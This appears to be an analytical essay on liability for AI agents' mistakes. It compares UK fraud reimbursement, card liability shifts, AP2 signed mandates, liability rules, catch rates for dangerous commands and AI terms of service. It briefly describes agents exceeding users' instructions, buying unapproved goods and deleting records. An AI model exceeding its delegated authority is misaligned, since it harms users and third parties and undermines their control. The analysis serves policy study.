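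In Britain, a customer's approval of a payment doesn't always decide who bears the loss. Fraudsters often trick people into sending money themselves, for instance by posing as their bank. These payments count as authorised because the customer confirmed them, but since October 2024 British banks have had to reimburse most victims, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. Freshfields (2026) treats this as a possible model for payments by AI agents. It would suit Omar, who would get his money back while the companies argued. But a bank can't easily tell an agent's mistake from a customer's change of mind.

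### How card networks shift the loss

The card networks' contracts also divide fraud losses between banks and shops. When a thief uses a stolen card number online, the cardholder's bank refunds the cardholder and normally takes the money back from the shop. The shop can avoid this by asking the bank to authenticate the buyer, for example with a code or a fingerprint check in the bank's app. If the bank confirms the buyer's identity and the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the bank usually bears the loss instead of the shop, which is called the *liability shift*.

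The rule works because it depends on one recorded fact and rewards the shop for a check that the bank can perform. The victim gets a refund either way. But the rule covers only fraud. If the buyer was the cardholder and the shoes never arrived, the shop is still liable.

Authentication shows who is paying, but the doubt about an AI agent is usually over what the user asked it to buy, and banks don't receive that information. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) describes a November discussion among payment companies about how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated. EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications behind card payments, is developing a framework that would let the companies involved in a payment see what the consumer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

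Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* says no liability shift exists yet for payments by AI agents. Mastercard lets shops accept such payments under their existing card agreements. American Express has promised to back purchases its customers make through AI agents registered with it. That promise resembles the British insurance rule, since one solvent company agrees to stand behind the agent, and it can refuse to register agents that cause too many losses.

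### Mandates for AI agents

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, would supply the missing record. It is a set of rules for the messages that a shopping agent, a shop and the payment companies exchange. Under the current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a shopping agent has to present two signed documents, or *mandates*. The checkout mandate shows the shop that the agent may buy these items, and the payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. AP2 has two modes:

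- **Human present.** The user sees the final basket and price on a screen and approves both. The signature covers that purchase only.
- **Human not present.** The user approves limits in advance, such as a maximum price. The agent later fills a basket and signs for it with its own key. It must present the user's earlier mandate too, so that the shop and the payment companies can check the purchase against the limits.

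If Omar had signed a limit of €120, the shop's software would have rejected the €400 shoes before he lost any money. AP2 calls the second mode "autonomous", but under the usual approval categories the purchase is closer to evaluator-approved, because software checks it against every limit. That software must be ordinary code with fixed rules rather than a language model, so the shopping agent can't get an exception by writing a persuasive message.

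AP2 also separates the agent from the screen where the user gives consent, and no language model may run that screen. This addresses the risk that the agent's software invents a click in its own chat window. But the shopping agent still drafts the limits that the user signs, so it can misunderstand the request, and a user in a hurry may not notice. AP2 also allows the shop or bank to rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the user's own credential, so the evidence of the user's approval may come from the company that supplied the agent, which has an interest in the outcome.

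In a dispute, the parties can bring together the mandates and the signed receipts. If checks show that these documents match, they count as evidence of what the user and the companies saw. AP2 does not specify how to use that evidence to resolve the dispute, how long the companies must keep it or how an injured party can get it. *Protocol Deep Dive*, a guide to an earlier version, describes an illustrative liability table that distinguished wrong purchases the user had approved from those the user had not. The current version records quite carefully whether the user approved a purchase, but it does not specify who pays if the purchase is wrong.

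That is probably sensible for a technical standard, which cannot override consumer law. According to AP2's website, work on it continues in the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in. But other companies have their own protocols. At a meeting in June 2026, lawyers and payment specialists discussed four competing ones (Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026)). A bank that receives four kinds of mandate may find it hard to apply one rule to all of them.

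A mandate also controls the payment but not the contract. If Sebastian Heyneman had limited his AI agent to 500 francs, the system could have blocked the 24,000-franc payment to the organiser at Davos. But the agent's emails might still have bound him to the sponsorship, and the organiser could have billed him for it.

### What general-purpose AI agents lack

Cars and card payments have several advantages that an AI agent tidying cloud storage does not.

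| | Automated cars | Card payments | General-purpose AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the record distinguishes | Person driving, system driving, takeover request | Buyer authenticated or not | Plans, standing permissions, evaluators and prompts, which can change at every step |
| Who designs the record | Regulators | Card networks and banks | Each product maker |
| Who pays the victim first | The car's insurer | The customer's bank, if the payment was unauthorised | Nobody in particular |
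| Typical loss | Injury and damage on the road | A known sum of money | Almost anything |

The lack of a standard record would be the easiest problem to fix. Regulators could require a few fields to be recorded for every irreversible action, much as the UN did for cars, and AP2 shows that competing companies can at least exchange signed approvals. Someone other than the product maker should hold a copy of the record, given what happened in the Tesla case.

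Finding someone to pay first is harder. Participants in the June meeting thought that a clearly regulated entity needed to be responsible for AI payments. Banks can fill that role because every payment passes through one. No such company stands between an AI agent and a client's folders, except perhaps the storage provider, which did nothing wrong and would object to insuring other people's software. A legislature could require deployers to buy insurance, but insurers have decades of data on car crashes and very little on AI agents that delete files.

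Payments are also easier to undo. A bank can return €400, and businesses can arrange something similar by contract. IMDA's working group imagined a company whose AI agents buy goods all week while a person reviews the purchases once a week. The company could negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within seven days, so the reviewer could still reverse one they didn't approve. For the deleted bookings, the equivalent would be a storage provider that keeps deleted folders for thirty days.

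The hardest part of the car record to copy for AI agents is its short list of states. Most of the time, either a person or a system is driving, though even that division became unclear when McGee pressed the accelerator. With an AI agent, an employee may approve the plan and an evaluator may approve the command, while nobody approves the choice of folder. An April 2026 IMF note proposes separating the stage at which an AI agent forms an intention from the stage at which a system authorises the payment. This simplifies the record because only the second stage needs an approval. It works for payments because the authorising system can compare a price with a limit.

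The storage firm's manager could likewise sign a mandate for the AI agent, and the storage provider would check each deletion against it, as a shop does under AP2. A mandate limited to the folder for temporary files would have saved the bookings, but one covering "folders nobody has opened for a year" would have allowed the deletion, even with every signature valid, because the mandate has no field for whether the client still needs its records.

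## Comparing liability rules by the behaviour they encourage

A signed mandate or a click in a log affects who pays only if the law or a contract gives it that effect. Lawmakers could treat the approval status of the deleted bookings in four ways:

- Under a *status rule*, the approval status decides who is liable. The firm pays if its employee confirmed the deletion or switched the checks off, and the product maker pays if its evaluator passed the deletion.
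- Under a *blind rule*, courts ignore the status. Some other fact, such as who put the AI agent to work, determines who pays.
- Under an *evidence rule*, the status helps to show whether someone took reasonable care, and the other side can rebut it. Negligence law already works roughly like this.
- Under a *recourse rule*, the client can claim the same sum from the same party in all three versions. The status matters only when that party tries to recover a share from the others.

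Companies would adapt their products, prompts and logs to whichever rule applied, so a rule that seems fair after one accident could make later accidents more likely.

### What economists look for in a liability rule

Economists usually prefer the rule that minimises the combined cost of accidents and precautions. The Hand formula, Learned Hand's test for carelessness, serves this aim. If several parties could prevent the same accident, economists look for the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who could do so at the lowest cost.

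Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, apply this idea to AI agents. Users may be unable to detect or fix a dangerous defect in an AI agent, which is a reason to make the provider liable. But a provider can't anticipate everything its customers will do, and may not want to accept a risk it can't estimate. The economist Ronald Coase argued that people who can bargain cheaply will reach an efficient arrangement whoever bears the loss at first. Gabison and Xian would therefore let providers and users divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified who bears it by default. Such a contract doesn't help the client, which has no chance to bargain with the product maker.

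Often more than one party should act. The firm can restrict what the AI agent can access, and the product maker can improve the check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economist Steven Shavell to warn that a party who could reduce the harm but faces no liability for it will invest too little in reducing it. It criticises current law for exposing the person who approves the last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

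A good rule should also influence how often people do something risky, which economists call the *activity level*. Under negligence law, a firm that takes every reasonable precaution pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Suppose those accidents cost other people an average of €1.10 per command, and the firm earns €0.50 per command. The firm would keep running commands even though each one does more harm than good. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for the accidents, which would give it a reason to stop. This problem could become common, because *How to Count AIs* (2026) predicts that AI agents will cause harm even when the people who train, deploy and instruct them take due care.

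Finally, liability does little to deter people who can't pay. A firm with €20,000 in assets loses the same €20,000 whether it destroys records worth €100,000 or €1 million, so it has too little reason to prevent the larger loss.

### Two checks and a €10,000 loss

Suppose that every dangerous command that runs costs someone €10,000. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the automated evaluator caught 89%. The expected loss per dangerous command is therefore:

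- (1 − 0.136) × €10,000 = €8,640 with human prompts
- (1 − 0.89) × €10,000 = €1,100 with the evaluator

The evaluator saves €7,540. But a product maker choosing between the two checks will also consider how much of the loss it would have to pay.

| Who is liable | Product maker pays with prompts | Product maker pays with the evaluator | Cheaper for the product maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status rule | €0 | €1,100 | Prompts |
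| Blind rule, deployer pays everything | €0 | €0 | No difference |
| Recourse rule, product maker owes 30% | €2,592 | €330 | Evaluator |

The status rule rewards the product maker for choosing the weaker check, which leaves nearly eight times as much expected loss as the stronger one. The blind rule gives the product maker no direct reason to prefer either check, but the deployer has a strong reason to look for a better product.

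A small share of the loss is enough to correct the incentive. If the product maker bore 13% of the losses that follow human confirmation, it would pay about €1,120 per dangerous command. Using the evaluator would cost it slightly less, €1,100, even if it had to pay for everything the evaluator missed.

The same figures show when it is worth asking a person as well. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the evaluator saves €7.54 per command compared with prompts. A tester and the evaluator together would have caught 89.6% of dangerous commands, but this saves only another 6 cents per command, which pays for about seven seconds of an employee's attention at €30 an hour. The Hand formula would hardly require a prompt for every command, but it might well require one before the rare command that could destroy a client's only copy of its records.

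These results depend on the kind of danger. Yang and colleagues found that one evaluator had a 93% miss rate on vaguely worded tasks. At that rate, the expected loss would be €9,300, more than with Anthropic's testers, although the testers faced different commands. So the law shouldn't simply favour evaluators over people. A product maker that pays part of the actual losses has a reason to find out which check works best for which command.

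Customers could correct the status rule themselves if they knew the catch rates, since a firm that expects to lose €8,640 per dangerous command should gladly pay more for a product that cuts this to €1,100. But most buyers of office software don't know them. Anthropic did publish its figures, and it made the evaluator the default even though its terms make users responsible either way. Reputation and competition evidently matter too, but relying on them would be risky when the law encourages the opposite behaviour.

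### How companies and users would respond

Under the status rule, product makers would add more prompts because prompts are an easy way to transfer liability. If employees' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% as the number of prompts grew, as it did among Anthropic's testers, the expected loss per dangerous command would rise from €8,300 to €9,500, and the product maker would still pay nothing.

Making people liable for what they approve might encourage them to read more carefully, but the effect has limits. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily, accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. The clinicians were working in their own field, and an office employee with 60 prompts to answer is unlikely to do better.

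Users would also switch checks off. A sandbox would be a safer way to avoid constant prompts, but Anthropic concedes that it takes work to maintain. Under the status rule, a firm pays for both human-confirmed and autonomous deletions, so keeping the prompts gives it no legal protection. The product maker might welcome the change, because the log would then be evidence against the customer. *Operational Agency* would protect a developer from liability when a user deliberately gets round robust safeguards, but not when the developer should have foreseen the misuse and designed against it. Developers can easily foresee this misuse, because constant prompts are tiresome.

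Approval status also doesn't capture a kind of supervision that experienced users seem to prefer. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports on a study by Anthropic, which found that these users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the AI agent more often when something looks wrong. A log that records only approvals would mark the steps they watched but didn't approve as autonomous. If liability depended on approval, these users would have a reason to go back to approving each step, even if watching and interrupting works better.

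A rule that ignores who approved the act removes the firm's incentive to collect approval clicks. If the firm pays regardless of what the log shows, it will want whichever check prevents the most harm. But a party who never pays may become careless. Members of IMDA's working group worried that users would be less responsible if the law moved liability away from them. A product maker may also become careless if the law always makes the deployer pay.

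The evidence rule would encourage companies to design their logs to protect themselves from liability. A product maker could keep the warning, the click and the employee's name, but not record that the employee had answered 300 other prompts that morning. It might also avoid recording its own doubts. *Operational Agency* proposes that if an AI system's logs showed a risk, the law should treat the developer as having known about it. This is fair to victims, but it gives a developer a reason to stop the evaluator from writing "poorly authorised" beside the deletions it approves.

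To counter this, the law has to leave companies worse off if they don't keep records. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes holding the provider of an AI agent responsible for failing to maintain required logs. The European experts' presumption about missing logs would have had a similar effect. Either approach needs a short list of required fields, or companies will keep everything for fear of missing something.

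Under the recourse rule, companies would still have reasons to shape their logs, but the client would get its money without having to prove what the logs left out. The firm and the product maker are also better able to agree in advance on what to record. But they might not negotiate at all, because the product maker's standard terms already settle what gets recorded.

### What the terms of service provide

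Contracts matter especially now because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* predicts that, until then, contracts will determine whether human oversight is real, if anything does.

Some sample contract terms amount to a status rule. *Model Output Liability*, a guide from the small software company Zapvol, compares two clauses. If an AI agent is fully autonomous, the vendor bears primary responsibility for its decisions. If the product asks for confirmation before high-risk actions, the user is responsible for what happens after confirming. According to the guide, this holds even if the agent's recommendation was wrong. These terms give vendors a strong reason to add a confirmation prompt.

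Larger companies tend to make the customer responsible whether or not anyone approved the act. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for the actions that its "dots" and other agentic features take on their behalf, and require them to provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing actions. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to terms of service, dates these provisions to 30 September. OpenAI separately covers some business customers against copyright claims, but they lose this protection if they disabled or ignored relevant safety features. A record of a disabled check could therefore cost the customer money.

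Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions" and say they should not rely on any action without independently confirming its accuracy. They limit Anthropic's total liability to $100 or the user's last six months of fees, whichever is greater, and require users to cover claims arising from their use of the service. Anthropic applies these terms to Claude Code on its individual plans. The instruction to confirm accuracy is hard to reconcile with Claude Code's default auto mode, which doesn't ask users to confirm most actions.

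The terms of Splunk (2026), which sells software for monitoring computer systems, require customers to review and approve what its AI agents propose or do. Customers who fail to use the human controls Splunk provides must cover the resulting claims against the company. Splunk accepts liability for losses caused directly by a material defect in its own features, its gross negligence or its deliberate misconduct. But it does not treat inaccuracy in another company's AI model as a material defect, so a customer may have no claim for errors made by the model, the part most likely to make them.

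Some terms go further. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes an agreement in which the software company Docker disclaims liability for its AI agents' actions "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". The bank JPMorgan Chase makes customers responsible for their own AI agents even when an agent exceeds the authority they gave it. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks such clauses, so it has a reason to make them sound alarming, but the quoted wording is broad. According to ConductAtlas, the crypto wallet MetaMask also takes no responsibility for losses from an AI agent's "unintended autonomous behavior".

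A provider can also use its terms to reduce the duties it owes its customers. Stern and Greenwood point out in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that a company running a shopping agent might itself be the customer's legal agent, and so owe the customer loyalty. To avoid this, the company could describe itself as an independent contractor, provided its dealings with customers fit that description.

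These clauses could make a recourse rule almost useless. Suppose the storage firm pays the client €100,000 and a court would put 35% of the blame on the product maker. If the product's terms capped liability in the same way as Anthropic's consumer terms, and the firm paid €50 a month for the product, it could recover about €300 instead of €35,000. The product maker would then have little reason to improve its prompts. A legislature that wanted recourse to influence product design would have to set a minimum share that the terms could not remove.

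### When courts can refuse to apply the terms

Consumers already have some protection under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms. A standard term does not bind them if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance at their expense. A term that makes users responsible for the instructions they write would probably still bind them, but one that makes them pay for the company's careless design is much less likely to, especially if the product encouraged them not to check.

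IMDA notes that Singapore also limits disclaimers by statute. Under its Unfair Contract Terms Act, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it can exclude liability for other losses from negligence only if the term is reasonable. A term that makes a consumer cover the business's liability for negligence must also be reasonable. Part of the Act protects businesses that sign another company's standard terms, so a small storage firm could use it too. The EU's 1993 directive covers only consumers, although some countries, such as Germany, also review standard terms between businesses.

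Members of IMDA's working group asked whether there should be a limit on when a company can excuse a bad outcome by having warned that it was possible. Without a limit, each company in the chain could pass the risk on until it reached the user. A general warning that AI agents may act unexpectedly doesn't help a user avoid any particular accident, so it is a poor reason to make the user pay.

An unusual clause in Docker's terms (2025) bars customers from using its AI assistant Gordon if they live where certain disclaimers for it are unenforceable. Few customers could work out whether this applies to them, and a court is unlikely to let a company use such a clause to regain protection that the law has taken away.

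All these rules affect only the firm's recourse, not the client's claim.

### A formula for dividing responsibility

Under the recourse rule, someone has to decide how large each party's share should be. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose a way to calculate it from detailed records. They start with each party's *causal contribution*:

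causal contribution = probability of the harm given what happened − probability of the harm with that party's decisions removed or neutralised

A party's share is proportional to this figure if a reasonably informed party in the same role could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Whatever the formula doesn't assign to a particular party is a *residual institutional share*, which belongs to institutions that could have closed the gap, for instance through standards, certification or a compensation scheme, but failed to. All the shares must add up to 1.

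This comparison covers only the version in which the employee confirmed the deletion, and it leaves out the model developer. Given what everyone did, the loss of the bookings was certain. The probabilities below are invented.

| Party | What a careful party would have done | Probability of loss in that case | Causal contribution | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Looked up the folder before answering | 70% | 0.3 | 15% |
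| Firm | Kept the AI agent out of client folders | 0% | 1.0 | 50% |
| Product maker | Shown that the deletion was permanent and the client still active | 30% | 0.7 | 35% |

The contributions add up to 2.0, so the employee's share is 0.3 ÷ 2.0, or 15%. Under vicarious liability, the firm would normally pay this share as well.

The table assumes no institutional share, but the formula doesn't determine how large that share should be. If someone decided that regulators were 20% responsible for not requiring better prompts, the other shares would fall proportionally to 12%, 40% and 28%. The client would then be €20,000 short unless the regulators paid their share. This is a good reason to use the formula only for recourse, after the client has received the full sum.

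The larger difficulty is in the second column, because a party's contribution depends on what its decision is compared with. If "removing" a decision means that the employee refuses, the firm gives no access and the product maker leaves out the delete function, any one of these would have saved the bookings, so each contribution is 1.0 and each share is a third. If the comparison is with ordinary behaviour, the employee's contribution falls to 0.136, assuming that an ordinary employee catches as many dangerous commands as Anthropic's testers did. The firm's contribution would be zero if most small firms give their AI agents the same access.

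No log can show which comparison is right, because that depends on what each party should have done. Hu and colleagues accept that people must decide and document the parties' obligations before the system goes into use. In one of their examples, an AI agent browsing the web types a badly aimed search, and their monitoring software flags this as an early sign that the task may fail. They attribute the problem to the developer of an add-on, who had not specified limits on what it should retrieve. The log records the search, but someone has to judge whether the developer should have set those limits.

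A court must also judge whether the loss was foreseeable. Hu and colleagues treat an end user's share as negligible unless the user authorised the action beforehand or someone disclosed the risk. The employee authorised the deletion, but the prompt did not mention that it was permanent. If a court concluded that the employee could not have foreseen the loss, their 15% would disappear, even though the log entry would still be "human-confirmed". The firm would then bear 59% and the product maker 41%.

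### Insurance and deposits

Neither recourse nor a careful division of responsibility helps the client if the party who must pay has no money. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk AI agents might have to buy insurance or post a bond before they can be certified. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that all AI agents carry liability insurance or put up cryptocurrency as a deposit against future damage. The proposal would first make an AI agent's creator or operator liable, and later move towards insurance and deposits.

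A deposit is simple but covers only as much as someone was willing to set aside. A €10,000 deposit would pay for one dangerous command in the earlier example, or a tenth of the client's bookings. Insurance spreads the loss over many customers and can cover much larger sums. An insurer also has a reason to care about the quality of the checks, because it must pay the losses. A customer who relies on prompts costs it €8,640 per dangerous command and a customer with the evaluator costs it €1,100, so it should charge the first a higher premium.

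These are still proposals. Until insurers have more data on claims, they might base premiums on approval status because it is easy to record. That would encourage the same excessive approval prompts as the status rule. They would do better to ask for test results on the kinds of commands a customer runs.

### The case for letting the status decide

The status rule still has advantages. A small firm could predict its liability without hiring a lawyer, and an insurer could price the risk more easily. Evidence would cost little, because a court can read a log entry in a minute without hearing experts on prompt design and model training. Card networks already use a rule of this kind when they shift fraud losses from shops to banks.

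The rule also respects people's choices. Someone who could have reviewed each action but chose speed, understanding the risk, has little reason to complain if harm follows. Yao describes a user's informed decision to switch to autonomous mode as a "user-authorized relaxation of control". A person who insists on approving everything has likewise chosen to be in charge, and knowing they may have to pay for mistakes may make them read the approval prompts.

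The arguments about certainty and cheap proof for the status rule are weaker than they look, because other rules can offer the same benefits. If the deployer always pays the client first, everyone knows in advance who will pay the client, and the client needs no approval log. The status rule is cheap to apply only when the status is clear. If different steps of one task have different statuses, the parties would spend money arguing about which log entry counts. The card networks' rule avoids this problem, and it relies on a check that the bank controls. With an approval prompt, the employee does the checking, but the product maker decides what the employee can see.

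The argument from choice is better, but it applies mainly to the user's own losses. Someone who disables a clear and specific warning and then loses their own files has a weak claim against the product maker. If a firm disables the warning and a client is harmed, that choice can fairly increase the firm's share of the loss when it seeks recourse. But it is a poor reason to reduce the client's compensation, because the client did not choose the setting and probably didn't know that the firm used an AI agent.
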